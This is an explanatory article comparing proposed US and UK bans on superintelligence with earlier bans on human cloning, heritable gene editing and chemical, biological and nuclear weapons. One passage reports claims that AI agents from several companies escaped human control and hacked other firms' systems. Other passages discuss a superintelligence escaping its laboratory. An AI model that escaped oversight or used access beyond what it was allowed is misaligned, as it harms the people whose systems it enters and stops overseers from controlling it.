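# Legal precedents cited for and against a ban on superintelligence

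## The proposed bans and the precedents cited for them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies are trying to build it. A growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to stop them, arguing that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom each proposed a bill to do this.

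States have already restricted human reproductive cloning (creating and implanting a cloned embryo to produce a child), heritable gene editing (changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that a resulting child can pass on), and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence cite these cases as evidence that such a ban can work, while opponents cite them as reasons to doubt it. How well each comparison holds depends on what the proposed bans would forbid.

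### The Statement on Superintelligence and the two bills

In October 2025 a coalition of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders issued the Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a prohibition on its development. Lord Hunt writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the prohibition would stay in place until there was a scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong support from the public. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported in its newsletter that about two in three US adults in a poll published alongside the Statement opposed creating superintelligence, at least until someone proves it safe and controllable. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the signatories had not explained how a moratorium would work, which he thought was the difficult part. The blogger Scott Alexander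 answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and published its text on 23 September. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI, meaning systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start at once and end when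 a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.

The sponsors define superintelligence more broadly than most writers do, and they changed the definition between the announcement and the bill's text. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the later text requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with people at other tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, sets the threshold at AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system slightly better than people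 at two thirds of tasks would fall under the American ban but would not meet the treaty proposal's definition.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for the British Parliament, uses a threat to the state as its test, rather than a comparison with human intellect. A system qualifies if it can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system might therefore qualify just by being very good at hacking.

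Both bills also restrict precursors, meaning capabilities, resources or lines of research that could lead to superintelligence, and both list the automation of AI research as one. Critics focus on these restrictions. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), argues that the American bill's sponsors describe current models as having traits on their list, so the bill would outlaw systems now in use. If he is right, the older bans are weaker precedents than they first appear, since reproductive cloning was not in use when legislators banned it.

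Neither bill is close to becoming law. The Associated Press reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), published by Fortune, that the American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. That same week President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some AI safety advocates also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Casar has told an interviewer that in the new Congress he wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs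 and builds better AI, and that some Republicans might vote for it.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the British bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. The government refused to back it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally the first full debate, for 13 November. *Lawmakers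 seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (Pinsent Masons) explains that such bills very rarely become law without government support. MPs often bring them to draw attention to an issue.

### Whom a law binds and what it can forbid

Each bill would create domestic crimes and commit the government to seeking an international treaty. Under domestic criminal law, people and companies can be prosecuted and individuals can be imprisoned, whereas a treaty binds states. When a state breaks a treaty, other states can protest, impose sanctions or withdraw, but as a rule no individual goes to prison. A treaty therefore applies to a laboratory or company only through national implementation, which is each state's duty to turn the treaty's prohibition into its own law.

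Domestic crimes have the opposite weakness, because they usually apply only within a country's borders. Under ControlAI's draft, work that takes place wholly outside the United Kingdom is no offence. A British ban alone would not stop developers in California or China, and an American one would not stop those in China. Both proposals therefore include clauses on diplomacy. The American bill would have the new department work with the State Department toward international agreements. The British draft would require the Home Secretary to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting with other countries in each half of the year. It says the resulting treaty should include ways to verify compliance, through declarations, inspections or monitoring, and measures to induce other states to join.

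A law can also apply at different stages of a technology. It can forbid research (finding out how something might work), development (building it), possession, or use. A ban on use lets laboratories continue their work, while a ban on research stops people before anyone knows whether their work would have produced the forbidden thing. Both bills would apply at an early stage. Under Reason's interpretation, the American bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one precursor trait. The British draft would cover research aimed at automating AI research.

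The problem of dual use is harder at earlier steps. Lawyers apply the term to knowledge, material or equipment that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Uranium enrichment can supply a power station or a bomb, and the chips that train a model for drug discovery can also train a dangerous one. Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters his bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs" from the technology. He and Sanders therefore have to separate permitted from forbidden work within a single field of research, where the two share most of their methods.

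### Three claims and the precedents behind them

Advocates cite the older bans as evidence that rival states can agree to forgo a technology, that governments can enforce a ban, and that law can forbid research. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another. For example, two governments can sign a treaty when neither can check the other's compliance, and a country can imprison its own researchers for work that its rivals continue.

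| Precedent | What advocates cite it to show |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Rival states can agree; with its inspectors as the model, governments can enforce a ban |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Rival states can agree |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Rival states can agree |
| Restrictions on human cloning and germline editing | Law can forbid research; in the case of the UN cloning declaration (2005), states can agree |
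| US criminal penalties for nuclear weapons | Governments can enforce a ban, through prison terms for individuals |
| British rules on in vitro fertilisation (1990s) | Law can govern research early |

Most of the precedents are cited to show that states can reach agreement. The fullest list comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross. They left the choice of limits to later talks and did not ask for a ban on superintelligence as such, though their examples include AI that significantly improves itself without human authorisation. To show that agreement is possible, the organisers write in their FAQ that states negotiated and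 ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention "at the height of the Cold War". They also cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and the UN's declaration on human cloning, which is not a treaty.

The Cold War argument is good but slightly overstated. The United States and the Soviet Union joined both weapons treaties while they had missiles pointed at each other. But they concluded the biological convention in 1972, during détente, so it is better evidence that rivals can agree when relations are improving than that they can agree when relations are at their worst.

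Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, relies instead on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of the world's nations have ratified, and on a nuclear treaty of the 1980s that he does not name. He concedes that such agreements are imperfect but says they have made the world safer. Most of the countries that ratified the convention had no chemical weapons to give up, so the 98 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. A ban on superintelligence would likewise depend mainly on the signatures of the few states able to build it, above all the United States and China.

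Those states would want something in return. Aaron Scher, who presented a treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a trade in which the nuclear states kept their weapons and the rest of the world went without them but could use nuclear power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, offers a similar trade, in which countries renounce superintelligence and keep access to the benefits of safer AI. The parallel is incomplete because a ban on superintelligence would have no exception like the one that let five recognised nuclear powers keep the bomb.

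How easily governments could agree to a ban depends on what they believe they would be giving up. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If political leaders come to share his view, superintelligence will be easier to ban than the atomic bomb, which its owners wanted and could control. Trump took the opposite view in the week the American bill appeared, saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." A leader who believes this has a strong reason to keep developing it.

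Advocates have offered less on enforcement. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* propose that governments write the treaty into domestic law, with licences, audits and severe penalties. They also propose that an international body verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. When the organisers posted the call on an online forum, a reader objected that the biological convention was a poor example because its verification was weak and the Soviet Union had violated it. One of the organisers replied that they had known this history and that it was why the call mentions verification and enforcement. The reply is fair, but in making it the organiser conceded that the convention can support only the claim that rivals agree, not that anyone can hold them to the agreement.

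Casar's comparison concerns individuals. Common Dreams reported him as saying that the bill's maximum of 20 years in prison is the same as the penalty for "building a nuclear weapon" without authorisation. Sanders's office more cautiously called the penalties "similar". The comparison shows how grave the sponsors think the act is, but a maximum sentence is little indication of whether the authorities would detect the act in time. If the technology escaped control once built, punishment would come too late.

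The claim that law can forbid research has the least support in advocates' own writing, although the analogies began with it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter states that "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society," and a footnote gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (another name for heritable gene editing), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a germ more dangerous or more contagious) and eugenics. The footnote cites no statute, date or country. Eugenics also fits poorly in the list, because it was a policy that many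 governments once carried out themselves rather than a technology they paused. The phrase "legal precedent" appears in a different footnote, where it refers to the OECD's AI principles, which are not legally binding.

Hunt also writes that the United Kingdom regulated a powerful technology before it had fully materialised when it set standards for in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s. But the first child conceived this way was born in England in 1978, and the rules that followed permit fertility treatment and embryo research under licence. They show that a state can supervise a science closely, not that it can forbid one. Human reproductive cloning is a better test of that, because legislators in several countries made it a crime before anyone had shown that it could be done.

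## Bans on a medical procedure: human cloning and edited embryos

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from a cell of another sheep's udder, then placed the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. In principle the same steps would produce a human child. Editing embryos became practical in the 2010s with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Either technique produces a child only if someone transfers the embryo to a womb, and legislators have mostly targeted that transfer.

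### What the laws forbid

Britain already regulated embryo research when Dolly was born. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required a licence to create or keep a human embryo outside the body, and the government assumed it could stop reproductive cloning by refusing a licence. The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion party, challenged that assumption. The Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve, so in November 2001 a High Court judge held that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. As Klotzko recounts in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain*, the ruling removed both the means of prohibiting reproductive cloning and the legal basis for research cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos for study without starting a pregnancy.

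Parliament passed the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* less than three weeks later. Its single offence was placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", punishable by up to ten years in prison. Higher courts then overturned the ruling, which brought cloned embryos back under the licensing system, and in 2008 Parliament replaced the emergency Act with a wider rule. The law now forbids placing any embryo in a woman except a permitted embryo, which is made from an ordinary egg and sperm with no change to its DNA. This bans the use of both cloned and edited embryos, with an exception for a treatment that prevents mitochondrial disease, and the maximum sentence is still ten years.

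The 1990 definition described an embryo by the only method then known for making one, and within a decade a new method fell outside its wording. The 2008 wording avoids this problem by making any technique not yet invented illegal by default. Drafters of an AI law would struggle to copy this approach because AI has no equivalent of the ordinary egg and sperm from which to define a permitted system.

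British scientists may still clone and edit embryos in the laboratory under licence. In 2004 the regulator licensed a team in Newcastle to clone embryos, and in 2016 it licensed one at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit them. No licence can allow an embryo to be kept past the fourteenth day of development, according to a summary of the 1990 Act by RRM Academy, a medical education site. Keeping an embryo in the laboratory longer than that carries a maximum sentence of ten years, the same as implanting a cloned one.

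The United States has no federal law against human cloning. The House passed a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the bill also covered research cloning and did not pass the Senate, where many members wanted to ban cloning to produce babies but protect research cloning. By the late 2000s, about fifteen states had passed their own laws, which differ widely. Michigan bans both reproductive and research cloning, with up to ten years in prison. California bans only reproductive cloning, punishes it with fines, and expressly permits research cloning.

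Congress has used the budget to block trials involving edited embryos. A trial of a new medical product in people cannot lawfully begin until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received an application and allowed it to proceed. Since December 2015, a clause in the annual spending law has barred the FDA from using its funds to acknowledge any application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. The law treats such an application as never received, so the trial cannot lawfully begin. The clause creates no new crime, but a doctor who went ahead anyway would break the general law on unapproved drugs, which carries up to a year in prison for a first offence, or up to three years if there was intent to defraud or mislead. Congress must keep renewing the clause. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

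China's rule is the newest of the three. Since 1 March 2021, its criminal code has outlawed "the implantation of genetically edited or cloned human embryos into human or animal bodies", in the translation published by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, according to China Daily. Editing embryos in the laboratory remains legal with the right approvals.

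| Country | Forbidden act | Maximum prison term | Laboratory research that stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Placing any embryo but a permitted one in a woman | 10 years | Cloning and editing under licence, to day 14 |
| United States (federal) | Trying edited embryos in patients without FDA permission, which the agency cannot give | 1 year, or 3 with intent to defraud or mislead | Cloning and editing without federal money, where state law allows |
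| China | Implanting a cloned or edited embryo | 7 years | Editing, with approval and ethics review |
| Australia | Implanting a cloned embryo; creating one without a licence | 15 years; 10 years | Cloning under licence |
| Canada | Creating a human clone; making a heritable change to an embryo | 10 years | Neither cloning nor heritable editing |

Some countries criminalise some embryo research as well as implantation. Critics of the comparison with AI often say that these laws punish implantation and leave research alone, which is right for China and American federal law, and mostly right for Britain, but wrong for Australia, Canada and France. Under Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*, creating an embryo by any means other than fertilisation is an offence without a licence, and New South Wales' *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices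 Act 2003* lists heritable alteration of the genome as a separate crime. A scientist in Canada could go to prison for an experiment that is legal in Oregon. France punishes research cloning with up to seven years in prison and reproductive cloning with up to thirty.

The widest survey, by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues, covered 106 countries in 2020. It found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none expressly allowed it. Most had no specific rule on editing embryos in the laboratory, but 23 prohibited it and 11 permitted it. Scientific American had put the number of countries outlawing edited babies at about 30 the year before. The survey's count is probably higher because it also included guidelines and treaties.

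It is unclear which step in building AI corresponds to implantation. An embryo in a dish cannot become a child unless a doctor implants it, so a legislature can permit laboratory work and still prevent the birth by banning implantation. If a superintelligence could escape from the laboratory that trained it, a law that applied only to a product's release would not be enough. The Canadian and French laws would then be closer models, though fewer countries have followed them.

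### The UN declaration of 2005

France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Hardly any government favored reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about whether the treaty should also ban research cloning. The United States, Costa Rica, the Holy See and others insisted that it should, because they thought it wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it. They also argued that a narrower ban would be unenforceable, because once laboratories held cloned embryos, someone could implant one in secret. Belgium, Britain and their allies wanted each country to decide about research cloning for itself, since it might lead to treatments for conditions such as diabetes and Parkinson's disease.

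Neither side gave way, and in November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. A year later governments gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that thinks research cloning is compatible with human dignity can read this as permission. General Assembly declarations are not binding in any case, and Britain and China, which both voted against this one, continued their research.

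The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite this declaration as evidence that states can agree, but it is closer to evidence of the opposite. Governments agreed almost unanimously on banning reproductive cloning, then lost the chance of a binding treaty by trying to also forbid the research that led up to it. The American and British bills on superintelligence take the same risk with their lists of precursors. However, Costa Rica had a serious argument for the wider ban, and advocates of those lists now argue much the same, that by the time anyone can see the final step, it may be too late to stop it.

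Some European states went further. A 1998 protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on bioethics forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. It binds the states that ratified it, but Britain and Germany never joined.

### He Jiankui and the first edited children

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to produce children who could not catch HIV. He recruited couples in which the man carried the virus, and his team used CRISPR on their embryos to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need in order to enter cells. Twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, were born in autumn 2018, and a third girl was born in 2019.

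The journalist Antonio Regalado, not an inspector, exposed the project, as his colleague at MIT Technology Review recalls in a piece excerpted as Genetic Literacy Project's *In his own words* (2024). Regalado had found the trial in a public Chinese registry, where the team had entered it only that month. On 26 November 2018, the day after the story broke, the scientist announced the twins in an online video and drew nearly universal criticism (Cheng, 2019). Several American scientists, including the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, had known or suspected what he was doing, but none had made it public. The authorities therefore learned of the crime because the man responsible wanted credit for it. A company or an army that built a forbidden AI system to get ahead of its rivals would have less reason to announce it.

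The Chinese government ordered the work stopped within four days of the story coming out, Sherman (2018) reported, and a vice minister of science called it illegal. The Library of Congress (2018) reviewed the country's rules that winter and found that they prohibited making babies from edited embryos but set only light penalties, if any. The 2003 ethics guidelines contained no penalties. The rules on fertility clinics allowed a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) for the institution, and the criminal code had no offence that covered the procedure.

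Prosecutors therefore used a general offence, practising medicine without a licence. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Three years was the maximum for the offence unless prosecutors could show serious injury to a patient. China Daily (2020) reported that his illegal practices included forging ethical approval documents, and that he received a lifetime ban on research in the field. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

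The court published no judgment. Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that the public knew only what the state news agency had reported, and that the report described the crime ambiguously. They thought the crime was more than unlicensed medicine. The conviction shows that a determined state can imprison a scientist without a dedicated law. However, China did so in a closed trial by stretching an offence meant for quack doctors, and courts in countries with stronger protections for defendants might not have allowed this.

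The case also offers evidence about deterrence. The rules that existed in 2018 did not stop He Jiankui, and a small fine for the clinic was never likely to. An account published by the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, blames fragmented oversight, with Chinese institutions often having little idea what the others were doing. It adds that his consent form read more like a business contract to protect the researchers. Yet almost nobody else has tried. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely told the Financial Times, in *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026), that hundreds if not thousands of scientists could have done the experiment "if they had the money and stupidity". Few of them faced a long prison sentence for it, so much of the deterrence must have come from professional disapproval. Greely had already argued in a 2019 article that the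 profession should use that power, writing that He Jiankui's career "needs to be ruined", though not necessarily forever.

China created a specific crime covering edited embryos only after He Jiankui's conviction. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* misleadingly called it retrospective legislation that justified his jailing. The amendment took effect more than a year after his conviction and played no part in it. In 2024 the science ministry added an ethical guideline that rules out all clinical research on heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* (2024).

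He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and went back to research. Zhai (2023) records that two ministries had barred him from reproductive medicine and from further work on gene editing. But by January 2026 he was telling WIRED that he had an independent laboratory in Beijing and $7 million from private donors. Slashdot's summary of that interview, *He Went To Prison for Gene-Editing Babies*, reports that he now wants to edit embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease. Because China forbids this, he plans to hold the human trials in South Africa. Little seems to remain of the lifetime ban. The prison sentence kept him from the work for about as long as it lasted, and the stricter Chinese law seems mainly to have changed where he intends to do it.

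Companies have since entered the field. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study heritable editing, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its backers. It says it will not attempt a pregnancy until research has shown the technique to be safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Laboratory research is also advancing legally, since a law that forbids only implantation allows work that makes the forbidden act steadily easier. In June 2026, Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* reported on a team that had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and on colleagues who feared where this would lead.

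Chinese oversight still has gaps too. In November 2026 the authorities dismissed two researchers after a child died in a gene-editing trial, which treated living patients and involved no embryos. The Straits Times reported in *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) that the scientists had failed to flag warning signs from tests on primates and had left the death out of their paper. Qiu (2026), in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, argues that regulation alone will not fix the conditions behind such cases.

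### Why there are no human clones

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, gives the simplest form of the advocates' argument in an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He says that someone who could clone people and improve their DNA would make a lot of money, but that society found the idea disgusting, stigmatised it and eventually banned it, and that there are no human clones on the street today. He concludes that because society stopped one profitable technology, it can stop another.

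No human clone has been confirmed in the nearly three decades since Dolly the sheep. But Tegmark's example also includes altering human DNA, and he does not mention the three children born from embryos that He Jiankui edited.

The bans may also have contributed less to the result than he suggests, because cloning is difficult. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by the same method in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. The South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk turned out in 2005 to have faked his cloned human embryos, despite generous state support. Anyone who tried to clone a child would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps badly damaged babies, which is reason enough for most doctors to refuse even where cloning is legal.

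Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, made a different objection in 2023. He wrote that several well-funded companies were trying hard to build artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work. He thought this had never been true of human cloning, but said he could be wrong. He was close to right, since the few groups and individuals who announced plans to clone a child around 2002, including a company founded by a religious sect, had no serious money and produced no evidence of success.

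Barnett added that the benefits of advanced AI would be larger and come sooner. The hardware also has uses that nobody wants to ban, such as video games, and few people feel disgust at a chatbot. One of his critics replied that disgust can be learned, since eugenics was respectable until the Nazis practised it, and that a ban need only cover very large concentrations of chips, at least at first. The second reply is stronger. It answers the point about video games, but only until better methods let someone train a dangerous system on less hardware.

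Advocates can also say that Barnett has cause and effect backwards. Investors avoid a business that could send its founders to prison, so the bans may partly explain the lack of cloning companies. This is probably partly true, and it makes timing important. California outlawed reproductive cloning in the year Dolly was announced, before an industry could form and hire lobbyists. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to act against some of the richest companies in the world.

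Heritable editing will soon test these bans better than cloning did, because it now has companies, investors and plausible customers. If the bans hold against them, Tegmark's case will be much stronger. Even so, $30 million is a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend.

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt. His argument relies more on the taboo than on the law. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he says that tens of thousands of people could edit an embryo on their own, but almost none do because scientists agreed not to. He adds that those who get caught lose their funding and their standing. This is his answer to people who fear that a ban on superintelligence would need a police state. His general point is fair, and Greely's estimate supports it. But Bourgon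 does not mention He Jiankui either, the best-known offender, who has found new funding and intends to edit embryos again.

A taboo on editing embryos is good enough if nearly everyone obeys it. The three girls were the victims of a reckless experiment, but their births did not spread the technology or make the ban pointless for everyone else. Barnett pointed out that AI differs because others can cheaply copy a system once somebody has trained it. A single violation in several decades, as happened with edited babies, might therefore be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

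Barnett worried more that a ban might last too long. He divided past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. Scientists paused work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, in 1974 and resumed it the next year. The American government paused funding for certain experiments with dangerous viruses in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. The moratoriums on human cloning, heritable editing and nuclear tests in the atmosphere became indefinite. He expected the same of a pause on AI, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe.

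The history of heritable editing gives Barnett some support. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. More than ten years later, no government has declared those conditions met. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions for lifting its prohibition. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would see such a delay as the precaution working, while Barnett counts the medicine and wealth that people would go without in the meantime as losses.

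## Treaties against weapons: what is banned and who checks

A country's police can arrest a doctor who implants an edited embryo, but they are unlikely to arrest their own government's officials for making weapons. Weapons treaties therefore rely on international inspectors, foreign spies or defectors to detect violations. The three main treaties differ greatly in how much access they give outsiders.

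### Biological weapons: no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Treaty lawyers call this test, which depends on what the germs or toxins are for, the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a vial of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify a tank of it. Because the convention names no particular germs, it also covers any that scientists have yet to discover or engineer.

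The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the job of checking whether members keep germs for peaceful purposes or for weapons. A handful of officials in Geneva handle its paperwork. Members are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories, but many do not, and no one checks the reports. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

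The Soviet Union broke the convention almost from the start. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that became the centre of a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the breach in 1992, but nobody went to prison for it. The United States and Russia still accuse each other of violating the convention, as Finke records, and it provides no independent way to settle the matter.

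### Chemical weapons: lists and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. It uses the same purpose test, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a quantity suited to that use. It also has three lists of chemicals for inspectors to watch. The first includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and the third includes phosgene, which factories use in bulk to make plastics. Governments declare their stocks and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Before the pandemic, OPCW inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year.

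The system worked well on weapons that governments admitted having. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of it in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

Syria's government lied about giving up its chemical weapons and received only a mild penalty. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, President Assad joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. His forces later attacked again with sarin and chlorine. The lists omit chlorine because water companies need it, but under the purpose test it counts as a weapon when a helicopter drops it on a town. The OPCW's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

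Inspectors learned how much Assad had hidden only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. In August 2026 the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In November the new government announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reported. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member ever used this power against Assad or anyone else.

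### Nuclear weapons: a bargain and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 190 or 191 members, depending on whether one counts North Korea. The five recognised nuclear powers, which all tested a bomb before 1967, may keep their weapons but in return must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members renounce the bomb and must accept inspections of their peaceful nuclear work.

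A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks both materials. Governments declare what they have and where. Inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal the containers and leave cameras running. They aim to detect theft or diversion before anyone has enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that this work involves more than 700 facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

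India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it. North Korea joined, announced in 1993 that it would leave, reversed that decision, then left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. No other member has withdrawn. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, so the treaty has probably done a good deal to limit their spread.

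Iran is now its hardest case. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Nobody outside Iran can say what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade.

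Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, calling access "Iran's legal obligation", and reports that a second war, which began in February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran's ambassador answered that blaming his country for the lost monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the state broadcaster. Grossi is right about the law, since being bombed does not release a member from inspections. But the ambassador has a point about the sequence, because the bombing prevented an inspection already scheduled at Isfahan.

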